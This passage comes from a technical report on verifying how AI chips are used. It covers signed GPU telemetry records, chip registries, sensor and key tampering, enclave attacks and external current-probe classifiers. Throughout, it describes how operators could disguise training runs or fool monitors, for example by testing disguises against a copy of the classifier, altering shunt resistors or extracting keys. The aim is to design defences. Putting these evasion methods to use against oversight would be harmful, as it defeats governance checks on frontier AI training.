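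How much software the verifier has to trust depends on where the readings are signed. If an agent on the host signs them, the verifier needs all three protections. If the GPU's own firmware reads the counters and signs the readings, the agent only forwards them. If the verifier then also runs the classifier on its own computers, it doesn't need to attest any software on the host.

### The fields

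Suppose the GPU takes nine readings a second, as in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, and signs them in one-minute batches. Record number *n* could then look like this:

body<sub>n</sub> = (chip identity, *n*, device time, nonce, firmware measurement, readings, h<sub>n−1</sub>)

h<sub>n</sub> = H(body<sub>n</sub>)

signature<sub>n</sub> = Sign(chip's private key, h<sub>n</sub>)

H is a hash function, so h<sub>n−1</sub> is the hash of the previous record. The sizes in the table are illustrative and assume 48-byte hashes and 96-byte signatures.

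| Field | Bytes | False report it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | 16 | Passing off another GPU's readings as this one's |
| Readings | 2,160 | None by themselves |
| Sequence number | 8 | Leaving out individual records |
| Device time | 8 | Hiding a period in which the chip made no records |
| Verifier's nonce | 32 | Replaying old records |
| Firmware measurement | 48 | Inventing values with altered or outdated firmware on a genuine chip |
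| Hash of the previous record | 48 | Replacing an earlier record after the event |
| Signature | 96 | Inventing or editing values on the host |

NVIDIA's attestation report already has four of the fields a signed measurement record would need: the chip's identity, the nonce, firmware measurements and a signature. The readings, sequence number, device time and link to the previous record would be new.

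The sequence number and the device time reveal different omissions. If the operator deletes record 500, the verifier sees a jump from 499 to 501. Switching the chip off for an hour leaves the numbers consecutive, but the times on either side are an hour apart. Each record also contains the hash of the previous one, so if an operator manages to wind the sequence number back and produce a less incriminating record 500, its hash won't match the one in record 501.

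Firmware can't be trusted to report its own measurement, because an altered version could insert the approved hash. Code that runs earlier in the boot process has to measure the firmware and keep the signing key away from it if it fails the check.

The nonce and the record's arrival time together show roughly when the chip signed the record, even if the chip's clock is wrong. The verifier can send the same nonce to every chip because each chip signs with its own key.

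Some AI data centers keep their machines off the internet for security and might load a new nonce only once a day. The hashes would still link all the records between Monday's nonce and Tuesday's, so the chip must have signed them between those two times. But the verifier would have to rely on the chip's clock to tell when during that day each record was signed.

The GPU should also take readings and sign them on a fixed schedule. If it signed whenever the host asked, an operator could train at full speed, pause briefly, and request a record during each pause.

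Signed sequence numbers and nonces let a verifier detect an operator who serves customers on Monday, trains a model on Tuesday, and submits Monday's readings for both days. Monday's records are numbered 1 to 1,440 and contain Monday's nonces. For Tuesday, the verifier expects numbers 1,441 to 2,880 and new nonces. Monday's records would fail this check unless the operator edited them, which would invalidate their signatures.

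### Storing and checking the records

The readings take up little space, even for a large site:

9 readings × 4 bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.1 MB per GPU per day

3.1 MB × 100,000 GPUs ≈ 311 GB per day

The other fields add 256 bytes per GPU per minute, which brings the total to about 348 GB a day, or 127 TB a year, at an average of 4 MB a second. With one signature per GPU per minute, the verifier must check 100,000 / 60 ≈ 1,670 signatures a second, which is a modest load for a server.

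Signing every second would require 100,000 checks a second, and the extra fields would take up seven times as much space as the readings. Signing once an hour would require only 28 checks a second, but the verifier might wait an hour for evidence.

Because each record includes the hash of the one before it, a valid signature on the latest record also covers every earlier record in the chain. A verifier could therefore receive a record each minute but check only one signature in 60, along with all the hashes. Data volume and computing requirements are unlikely to prevent adoption of such a scheme.

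### Chips that never joined

Signed records can't reveal GPUs the verifier doesn't know about, because the signatures come only from enrolled chips, meaning those whose public keys the verifier holds.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry of public keys that a verifier can compare with records of who owns each chip. It recommends that the chip generate its own key pair, so that the private key never exists outside it. The registry would have to receive the public key before the measurements begin. Otherwise an operator could generate a key pair in software and claim that it belonged to a GPU.

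To help reveal hidden chips, the registry would need an entry for every chip the manufacturer makes before it leaves the factory. Each sale would transfer the entry to the new owner. If a chip then sent no records, the verifier would know whom to ask. An owner who claimed to have scrapped it would have to show the remains or prove its destruction. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes chip registries, along with licensing and caps on computation.

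A registry would still miss chips sold before it began and chips from manufacturers that didn't take part. Inspectors could look for these by checking a random sample of the chips at a site. If a fraction *f* of the chips are unregistered and the inspectors check *m* of them, then:

P(finding at least one) ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*m*</sup>

If 1% of the chips are unregistered, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Larger sites don't need much larger samples to get the same chance at the same percentage. The calculation assumes that the inspectors know about the building and can enter all of it. An operator with a secret site would defeat both the sampling and the registry.

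### Gaps in the records

An operator could also switch off the reports from enrolled chips and blame a fault. Some faults will be real. O'Gara and colleagues note that GPUs and network equipment in large clusters fail often enough that any scheme needs a way to replace them. The fields of the record can help to check whether a claimed fault is real.

If the device keeps copies of its records, a network failure should only delay them, not destroy them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) specifies a monitoring processor with enough memory for months of logs. At 3.5 MB a day, 90 days of records would take up about 313 MB. An operator who said a cable had failed could send the missing records after the repair.

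Each record could include the total energy the chip has ever used, which would take another 8 bytes. A verifier could use this counter to test an operator's claim that the chip was switched off.

NVML's energy counter restarts when the driver reloads, so this test needs a counter that the operator can't reset. O'Gara and colleagues describe a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value without power. Writing every change to flash memory would be slow and wear the memory out, so they suggest keeping the count in faster memory and adding a capacitor that stores just enough energy to copy the count to flash when the power fails.

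The hardest excuse to test is that the GPU kept working but its signing function broke, because the verifier would then have no records from that chip to examine. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device send a regular "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any device that stops sending it. They propose this for detecting physical tampering, but the same rule would work for missing telemetry.

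A stricter rule could count every unexplained minute as training at full power. This would give the operator a reason to repair faulty chips quickly, though an honest operator with unreliable hardware would look worse than it was. The verifier could allow for this by tolerating a small share of missing minutes. How small depends on the training run it wants to catch. Suppose each GPU performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, roughly what an H100 achieves. The number of GPUs needed to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year is:

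10<sup>26</sup> / (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds) ≈ 7,900

To complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year at a site with 100,000 GPUs, the operator would have to hide 7.9% of all GPU time. For a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, the operator would have to hide about 0.8%. A rule that tolerated 0.1% would let the operator hide the work of 100 GPUs, which over the year is about an eighth of the smaller run. The allowance therefore doesn't have to be zero, but an operator with several sites could combine the work hidden at each.

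The pattern of the gaps also matters, because hardware faults mostly affect scattered chips at different times, whereas a large training run needs many connected GPUs at once. A verifier could tolerate an occasional gap from a single chip but investigate if 500 neighbouring chips stopped reporting for the same week. A power cut or a failed network switch could also cause this, but either would leave other evidence.

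### The program behind the readings

Even with complete records from every chip, the verifier has to infer the program from its effects. If an operator disguises training as inference, the GPU will sign accurate readings of the disguised job. With signed records, Rahman and Tajdari's detection rates would apply to a dishonest owner, but they wouldn't improve. The operator would have to go back to disguising the workload, which would slow it down.

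A log of the instructions sent to the GPU would be closer to direct evidence. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator might process ten kernels a second and that describing each would take about 1 kilobyte. That comes to 864 MB per GPU per day, about 280 times as much data as the nine counters produce. The log would also expose far more of the developer's methods.

Another option they discuss is to copy the GPU's memory at random moments and store only a hash of each copy in secure hardware. An auditor could later ask the developer for the full copies, check them against the hashes, and demand the code and data that explain how each copy led to the next. This could show quite convincingly what the developer ran, but the auditor would see the model itself.

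Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on records of how developers train models. In EQTY Lab's approach, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, hardware keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the software first loaded, and a session key signs the code and data loaded later. These signatures identify the program, which NVML counters can't do. But an auditor still needs detailed logs of the software and data, and a developer can avoid the scheme by using other machines.

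### Raw readings or a verdict

The device could send its readings to the verifier, or it could run the classifier itself and send only a signed verdict. A device that gave one yes-or-no answer every 30 seconds would produce 2,880 bits a day, or 360 bytes, not counting signatures.

The main reason to send only a verdict is privacy. A year of NVML readings from every GPU would show a competitor when a laboratory started its training runs, how many chips it used and how often the runs failed, though not the model's weights or training data. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even the fear of such leaks could make developers race harder to stay ahead. A verifier who received only verdicts would still learn when training happened, but much less about how it was done.

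However, nobody outside could check the verdict. If the record said only "training", a developer would struggle to show that it was a false alarm. Petrie and Aarne recognise that the developer may not want to reveal its real workload, and suggest that it could instead produce a small, harmless program that causes the same false alarm. This might work for a simple fault in the classifier, but a false alarm that depends on the scale of the job could be hard to reproduce with a small program.

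Keeping the readings also lets the verifier correct old mistakes, since, as Petrie and Aarne point out, it could improve its classifier and rerun it on old logs. This might deter an operator that wanted to keep its violation secret, because a later classifier could detect what the current one missed. It would do less to deter one that expected to finish its model and then leave the agreement.

A classifier on the device is also harder to update and to keep secret. If the verifier holds the readings, it can change its own software overnight. If the classifier runs on the device, the verifier has to get an update onto every GPU, and the operator may prefer the old version. Petrie and Aarne propose a license that the device needs to keep working and that specifies the oldest version allowed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives every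 three months as an example of how often a device might have to update.

Keeping the classifier secret matters because an operator with a copy can test disguises against it in advance. In one of Rahman and Tajdari's simulations, a copy of the classifier ran alongside the job. The job trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 0.30, and switched to other work when the estimate rose. Tactics that used such inside knowledge evaded an earlier version of the classifier up to 94% of the time. After Rahman and Tajdari retrained it on some of these attacks, it caught between 43% and 87% of those it hadn't seen.

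Encrypting the classifier would not fully solve this, because an operator who can read the verdicts can still learn by trial and error which disguises work. The device could also encrypt the verdicts so that only the verifier could read them. But O'Gara and colleagues want owners to know what information leaves their chips, and operators would have good reason to distrust a device that sent messages they couldn't read.

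Including the previous record's hash in each record allows a compromise in which the device sends its verdicts and the hash of each record, while the readings stay at the site. The operator couldn't secretly rewrite the readings later because the verifier would already have the hashes. Petrie and Aarne compare such a log to an aircraft's black box, which investigators open only after an incident. They also suggest giving regulators the logs after a delay, when the information is less commercially valuable.

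| | Raw readings | Verdict only | Verdict, with readings stored at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Verifier sees when and how hard each GPU works | Verifier sees only the verdicts | Verifier sees the verdicts and hashes until someone opens the log |
| Auditability | Verifier can check any period again | Nobody can check a verdict later | Verifier can check later if the operator still has the log |
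| Ease of update | Verifier changes its own software | Every device needs a new classifier | Verifier can use a new classifier on old logs, but devices need updates for new verdicts |

The compromise is probably best between rivals who want to protect their secrets, but an operator facing an investigation might claim to have lost the log. A year of records from one GPU takes up only about 1.3 GB, so the rules could reasonably require operators to keep several copies and count a lost log as a violation. Where a regulator already receives sensitive data from the companies it supervises, raw readings would be simpler and easier to audit.

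### Hardware that could make the records

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that AI chips could issue signed certificates about their own activity, such as how long they had run, how much they had computed and whether the work looked like AI training. They based their proposals on an August 2024 workshop with researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

The readings would come from secure meters, which would count activity much as a GPU's performance counters do, except that users couldn't reset them. A small cryptographic module would hold the private key and sign each record with it. The chip would also need the monotonic counter and a clock that keeps the actual time, not just the time since the last start.

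A trusted execution environment on the chip could run the classifier, but O'Gara and colleagues think a secure meter and a cryptographic module might be enough to count operations. This favors sending raw readings instead of the classifier's verdict, because the smaller design has less code for an attacker to exploit and the chip doesn't have to run a classifier securely or accept updates to it.

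Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put the monitoring in a separate processor. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and everything outside. The guarantee processor can inspect the data and instructions that pass through, and signs claims about them. Its design would be open source so rival governments could check it for back doors.

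A guarantee processor could produce the record described above. It would have the key, the clock, the sequence number and enough memory for the logs, and it could measure power itself. Readings such as utilization are harder, because the GPU's own firmware calculates them. If the guarantee processor merely copied those values, the verifier would still have to trust that firmware.

Petrie and Aarne prefer a design that avoids this problem by putting the guarantee processor on the main path for data entering and leaving the chip, a position they call an interlock. The processor can then check the accelerator's work from outside by recomputing a random part of each result, instead of relying on the accelerator's reports.

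An interlock could also show which chips worked together, which separate records from each GPU don't show. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to count all the operations that could have contributed to a result. Each interlock keeps a list of chips and the number of operations each has performed. When one chip sends data to another, it sends its list too, and the receiver keeps the larger number for each chip *s*:

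count<sub>s</sub> = max(own count<sub>s</sub>, received count<sub>s</sub>)

total = sum of count<sub>s</sub> over all chips

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. With a separate entry for each chip, A lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list for a million chips would be about 30 MB. The interlock would still need a trustworthy count of the operations on each chip, which it might get from performance counters, the program code or power use.

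FlexHEGs don't exist as products. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes them as "conceptual hardware modules". Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on the rules they can support. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how much performance a chip would lose if a second processor handled all its communication.

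### Adding the function to existing GPUs

A firmware update could probably give recent NVIDIA GPUs a basic version of the record. Hopper and Blackwell chips already have secure boot, a signing key and a way to put a nonce in a signed report. Petrie and Aarne write that NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processor cores for internal management, and that the GSP, which uses some of these cores, can access everything on the chip. O'Gara and colleagues also think some governance mechanisms may need only new firmware or drivers.

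NVIDIA would have to write and sign the firmware update, which would need to connect the code that handles power readings to the code that uses the signing key. Only NVIDIA knows how difficult that would be. Monfared and colleagues caution that a vendor-supported secure channel may keep a workload confidential without guaranteeing an accurate account of the resources it used. The existing encrypted link doesn't provide that account, so the new firmware would have to.

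Existing chips may also lack a clock and a counter that keep running or hold their values without power. The firmware could work around this by starting a new chain of records after every reset. The verifier could use its nonces to work out how long the break lasted, but couldn't tell from the energy total whether the chip had been busy during the break. An operator might then reset GPUs often to create such breaks, so the rules would have to limit unexplained resets.

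Older GPUs such as the A100 lack NVIDIA's current attestation system, so a verifier might have to rely on an external device for them. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the server's management controller, since it already receives power readings and is fairly easy to swap. However, they note that an attacker could feed false data to it more easily than to a device on the main data path.

Ansari compares three ways to measure computation on a chip: reusing the existing performance counters, adding a guarantee processor, and spreading thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Reusing the counters is the cheapest and, in Ansari's view, the weakest against an adversary, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and they are accessible through firmware interfaces. Ansari suggests using them first for domestic regulation of cooperative cloud providers, and developing enclosed guarantee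 processors for cases that need more assurance. Signed NVML readings would fit the first stage, although an owner reporting on itself is a harder case than a cooperative provider.

Petrie and Aarne think a flexHEG, one of the more ambitious designs, could be ready in two to four years if it proved easy to add to existing hardware, by firmware update or as an extra component. If it had to be built into new chips, they estimate that those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Signing nine counters should take less time because it is a much smaller task than checking everything a chip computes, but NVIDIA has announced no plan to sign them.

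Research preprints from 2025 and 2026 do not appear to describe a prototype that signs GPU telemetry inside the chip, though a company could have built one without publishing it. Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", a category for plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the accelerator.

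*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes software that measures how long different parts of a GPU take to reach different regions of memory, and uses the pattern as a fingerprint of the chip. A cloud customer can run the test without special access to the machine. The resulting certificate could help show which GPU the customer has rented, but it isn't a signed history of the work the GPU did.

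## Tampering with sensors and extracting keys

A GPU that signed its own readings would stop software on the host from changing them, but the operator would still have physical access to the board. They could make the sensor measure wrongly, so that the GPU signed a false number, or extract the GPU's private key and sign any numbers they liked.

### False readings with valid signatures

The power sensor shows how a signed reading can be false. The monitoring chip on the board measures the voltage *V* across the shunt resistor, and the current follows from Ohm's law:

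I = V / R

*R* is the shunt's resistance, which the calculation treats as a known constant. If the real resistance differs from the assumed one, the error passes straight into the reported watts:

reported power = true power × (real R / assumed R)

Suppose the power calculation assumes a 5-milliohm resistor but the real one is 4 milliohms. A GPU drawing 600 watts will then report 480. If the GPU signs its readings, the record will pass every check, because nobody has changed the firmware or the data. The signature covers the sensor's output, and no field in the record describes the resistor.

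NVIDIA designed the GPU's security features for a different problem. The main goals that Nertney and Mandakolathur list for confidential computing all concern protecting a customer's code and data, not the accuracy of a power sensor.

A fixed error like this would help an operator less than being able to report any reading they liked. It shrinks every power reading by the same proportion, so the rises and falls that distinguish training from inference remain. The energy counter probably relies on the same sensor, so it would probably shrink too and still match the power readings. The temperature, however, would be too high for the reported power. With air at 25 °C and 0.08 °C of heating per watt, as in the earlier example, the chip would reach 73 °C, but the reported 480 watts would imply about 63 °C. Warm air or poor cooling could explain that gap on one GPU. A power reading 20% below those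 of neighbouring GPUs on the same job would be harder to explain, because sensors that haven't been tampered with mostly stay within 5% of the true power.

The board's power sensor also doesn't affect the readings for memory use or utilization, which the GPU's software computes. Tampering with the sensor might therefore defeat a rule that limits power or energy, but probably wouldn't be enough to fool a classifier that uses nine counters.

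### Extracting the device key

The private key is a more valuable target. With it, a program on an ordinary computer could sign records that contained the GPU's identity, the next sequence number, the verifier's latest nonce and nine invented counters. The verifier couldn't distinguish these signatures from the GPU's own. The operator would also have to keep the genuine records from reaching the verifier, which is easy because they travel over the operator's network. The key wouldn't let the operator change records that the verifier already held, or their hashes.

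NVIDIA stores each GPU's identity key in fuses that software can't read. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, argue that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract such keys using laboratory instruments made for examining and modifying chips. They don't report that anyone has done this to an NVIDIA GPU. Happel works for TamperSec, which develops protective enclosures for AI hardware, according to the company's recruitment post, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

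NVIDIA doesn't claim to stop such an attack. Nertney and Mandakolathur put "sophisticated physical attacks" outside the scope of confidential computing. Gu and colleagues describe the same limit and say that designers consider opening the GPU's package highly impractical. That assumption is reasonable for a cloud employee, who would have to take a GPU out of a guarded building and return it unnoticed, but less so for an owner, who can keep a GPU in a laboratory for months.

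Secure boot has a similar weakness. Petrie and Aarne warn that physical attacks can make some chips accept firmware that the manufacturer never signed. An operator who managed this on a GPU might be able to falsify readings before the GPU signed them, without learning the key.

### Cheap attacks on enclaves

The keys in server processors have proved easier to extract. In 2025 researchers published three low-cost physical attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the encrypted memory that processors use for their enclaves. Intel acknowledges that attackers could use the first two to extract attestation keys for SGX, one of its enclave technologies. TEE.fail extended the work to newer servers. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that it takes three minutes and defeats the latest protections from all three chipmakers. *Physical integrity, attestation,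 and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time at 15 minutes and the cost at $1,000.

The third chipmaker is NVIDIA, whose confidential computing mode requires an enclave on the CPU. TEE.fail attacks the CPU's memory, and neither Schneier nor the CPU vendors report that it exposed a key stored in a GPU's fuses. The attack therefore matters most for schemes that run the monitoring agent in an enclave on the host, because an operator with the CPU's key could imitate that enclave. Readings that the GPU signed with its own key wouldn't depend on the CPU's key.

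The vendors replied that physical access lies outside their threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this as the reason the company plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change Intel's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Intel offers a stronger memory protection mode against attacks like Battering RAM on some newer processors, but the TEE.fail attack also targets those processors, and Intel doesn't present the mode as a remedy for it.

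Vendors sometimes fix flaws outside their stated scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different flaw that also requires physical access, and AMD began releasing fixes for it in December 2025. Researchers keep finding new attacks, and in September 2026 The Hacker News reported another hardware attack on Intel's and AMD's enclaves.

Schneier rejects the vendors' reply, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Whether the vendors' position is acceptable depends on who guards the building. A customer of a large cloud company can reasonably rely on its locks and guards, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* considers that enough for most purposes. Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected. When an owner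 reports on itself, the guards work for the party under scrutiny, so a verifier should assume that the owner can obtain a processor's key. A later inspection might not reveal the tampering, since KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says that an attacker can carry it out without leaving any trace.

### Internal sensors and sealed enclosures

Moving the current sensor into the chip's package would make it much harder to reach. Petrie and Aarne expect attackers to have far more trouble changing signals that never leave the chip. But this change would take years, because manufacturers would have to design the sensor into new chips, and it wouldn't protect GPUs already in use.

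A sealed enclosure could go around existing hardware. It would have to contain the shunt resistors and the monitoring chip as well as the GPU, since enclosing only the GPU's package would protect the key but leave the power sensor exposed. Before sealing it, someone would also have to check that the operator had not already altered the sensor.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responding one also reacts immediately. In the flexHEG design by Petrie and colleagues, tampering would erase the private key and could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for checking past use, provided an operator couldn't open many enclosures unnoticed. They would add tamper response for rules about future use, because an operator that no longer minded being caught could break the seals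 and keep using the chips.

O'Gara and colleagues describe an enclosure that doesn't need a battery to protect its contents. It uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives a key from tiny variations in the enclosure's material. Opening the enclosure changes the material, so the device can no longer derive the key or decrypt its stored data. While the device is running, the PUF circuit also checks for tampering and deletes the key if it detects any.

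Another method protects a whole server. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) describes earlier work in which antennas inside a server monitored the radio signal between them. Inserting a needle less than a millimetre wide caused a detectable change in the signal. Operators could add such a system to existing servers, though several problems remain open, according to the paper.

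An enclosure also has to allow repairs and let out the heat of a GPU that may draw 700 watts. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne would accept a 1–2% increase in cost in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level political or company support. False alarms could add to the cost. If 0.1% of enclosures responded by mistake each year, a site with 100,000 GPUs would lose 100 keys. The verifier could inspect and re-enrol those GPUs if the response only erased their keys, but if it blew fuses, the chips would be useless.

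### Identifying a GPU without a stored key

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by its physical characteristics, so that there is no stored key to steal. Two GPUs of the same model differ slightly because manufacturing is imperfect. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2026), in *DRAWNAPART*, used such differences to identify devices through a web browser.

In Tee and Happel's method, the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and each unit records the values it reads. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip, so the recorded values form a fingerprint. A random number, called a seed, sets the delays in the race and so changes the fingerprint. Before the chip is sold, the manufacturer or verifier records its fingerprints for many seeds. Later, the verifier sends the chip one of those seeds and compares the answer with the recorded fingerprint.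 The verifier uses each seed only once, which prevents replay of old answers.

To compare fingerprints *a* and *b*, Tee and Happel add up the differences between their values:

distance(a, b) = Σ |a<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>|

They tested 24 rented H200s with two seeds and ten runs per seed, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the recorded fingerprints and two as later checks. The closest recorded fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, accuracy rose to 100% (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%).

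These are promising results for a first test, but 24 GPUs are far fewer than a data center holds, and a larger set will contain more chips that resemble each other. Every GPU in the test was already on record, and nobody was trying to imitate one. Tee and Happel say researchers still need to check whether fingerprints stay stable as a chip ages, moves or changes temperature, and whether an adversary could simulate a chip quickly enough to respond in its place. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting functions and keeping some secret, so that an adversary who had defeated the known ones couldn't be sure of passing the next check.

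Recording enough seeds would also take time. Each run lasts about 2.9 seconds. With eight runs per seed, one check a day for three years would require about seven hours of recording per GPU:

1,095 seeds × 8 runs × 2.9 seconds ≈ 25,400 seconds

Hourly checks would require about seven days per GPU.

A fingerprint could replace the key for identifying a chip but not for signing its readings. As with attestation, a correct response to a fingerprint challenge shows only that the right GPU was available, so the host could still submit invented power readings. A fingerprint would be most useful as a second check on identity, because an operator who had stolen a key and moved the GPU elsewhere would still need that GPU to answer the challenge.

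### One board or thousands

An operator gains little by tampering with a single GPU, because a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one year needs about 7,900 GPUs at the speeds assumed earlier. Each GPU has its own key, so a thief would have to extract each one separately. If each extraction took a laboratory one week, all 7,900 would take about 152 years of laboratory time, and some attempts would probably ruin the chip.

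Attacks on processor enclaves take much less work to repeat. With eight GPUs to a server, 7,900 GPUs need about 990 servers. One person spending 15 minutes on each server could attack them all in about 250 hours. One stolen key might be enough if the verifier accepted any genuine processor without checking it against a list of the operator's machines. The effort required is therefore a serious barrier to an owner extracting keys from GPUs, but a weak one to extracting them from processors.

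Software flaws are even easier to exploit at scale, since an operator who finds one in the signing firmware can use it on every GPU with the same version. Petrie and Aarne therefore demand full security against attacks that don't involve opening the hardware, but only resistance to those that do.

Tampering with many machines also gives inspectors more chances to find it. The formula for finding unregistered chips in a random sample of *m* applies here too, with *f* as the fraction of altered boards and one addition, the chance *d* that an inspector recognises an altered board:

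P(finding at least one) ≈ 1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)<sup>*m*</sup>

Suppose the operator has altered 7,900 of 100,000 boards and an inspector checks 60. The table shows how the result depends on *d*.

| Chance of recognising an altered board | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 1% | 5% |

If only one board at the site were altered, even a perfect inspector would have a 0.06% chance of finding it. The verifier can tolerate missing one altered board, but not thousands that show no trace of tampering. Tamper-evident enclosures make altered boards easier to recognise.

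Some proposals rely mainly on guarding the site. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design for checking AI hardware between parties that don't trust each other. The design requires guards, access controls and inspections, and never relies on seals, PUFs or hardware keys alone. Inspectors would check that devices were wired and installed correctly, without having to examine the silicon. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* would combine attestation with tamper-evident security cameras that outside parties could view.

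These measures may be affordable. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the materials for cheap enclosures, sensors, signal jamming and related defenses would cost less than 1% as much as the computers they protect. The estimate comes from a three-week project on stopping secret communication out of a data center, so it is only a loose guide to the cost of protecting power sensors.

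Operators also replace their hardware often. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip stays in use for about three years, so an attack would lose its value as new chips arrived if manufacturers had fixed the weakness in them. Manufacturers may not fix weaknesses that require physical attacks as long as they consider such attacks out of scope.

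## Measurements that do not depend on the counters

A verifier who can't trust the GPU's own sensor or key can measure the GPU with a separate instrument. The reading bypasses the GPU's firmware, the driver and NVML, so the operator can't edit it on the host or replace it with an old one. A verifier can also send the GPU a task and time the answer. In both cases, the operator can mislead the verifier only by changing what the hardware does.

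### A current probe on one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that senses changes in the current passing through it, around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 NVL. They recorded 930 five-second traces at about 10 million samples a second. Of these, 680 came from 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI conditions, such as sorting, copying memory and sitting idle.

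Their classifier calculates 30 features of each trace, most of which describe how the signal's power divides among frequencies. It then labels the trace as training, inference or non-AI work. Its labels were correct 97% of the time for models that were not in its training data. Labelling every trace as training would have been correct 55% of the time.

The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, the step that changes the model's weights, which does not happen during inference. Memory speed probably limits this step, so the GPU does less arithmetic and its current briefly drops.

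Almost all of the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second, so a much slower probe would work nearly as well. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy fell only to 95%. At two bytes per sample, the full rate produces about 1.7 terabytes per GPU per day, and the reduced rate about 6.6 gigabytes. A slower probe might also protect privacy better, since other researchers have used physical signals from GPUs to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks.

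The table shows the slowdown from each of Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises, across the four models for which they report it, and how often a classifier trained on the other three disguises detected each one.

| Disguise | Loss of training speed | Detection rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the optimizer update into pieces, with inference in between | 28–56% | 100% |
| Throttling the training | 39–42% | 100% |
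| Adding decoy inference between training steps | 48–56% | 99–100% |
| Adding decoy inference between LoRA updates | 34–69% | 48–88% |

LoRA was hardest to detect because its small update took up only about 1% of each recording and barely changed features calculated over all five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the update directly:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current / median current)

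The rule changes a trace's label from inference to training if the trace contains a deep dip made up mostly of low frequencies. This raised detection of disguised LoRA to 98–100%. Gargiulo and Kulp chose the dip threshold so that the rule would cause no extra false alarms on their own undisguised recordings, but it did cause some on recordings they kept out of that calibration. They didn't test the rule against an operator who knew about it and tried to fill in the dip.

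Using such probes in a data center would require physical access and, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, probably a continuous presence on site. The H200 NVL is a plug-in card with its own power cable, which is easy to put a probe around. Many large training clusters instead use GPU modules that draw power through a shared board, where a probe would be harder to fit.

### Checking for declared work

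A classifier built to detect training can miss a disguise that its designers didn't expect. To avoid this, Kimpson fitted a model only to the work the operator had declared and flagged anything else. Hidden training would then have to look like the declared work to escape detection, which is harder than just not looking like training.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on an H200 NVL, with the same kind of probe, while the GPU ran a small language model of 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data, gave each five-second window a score for how much it differed from the declared work. Kimpson set the threshold using separate recordings of declared work:

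threshold = 95th percentile of the scores in the threshold recordings

An alarm started when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. On the test day, the GPU switched between declared inference and 188 episodes of hidden training, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Kimpson's count of detections includes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the data can't rule out as many as six false alarms an hour during inference.

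An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor's alarm was also on almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work, and it flagged a training run that discarded every update and so never improved a model. An inspector would have to find out what had happened before accusing the operator of a violation.

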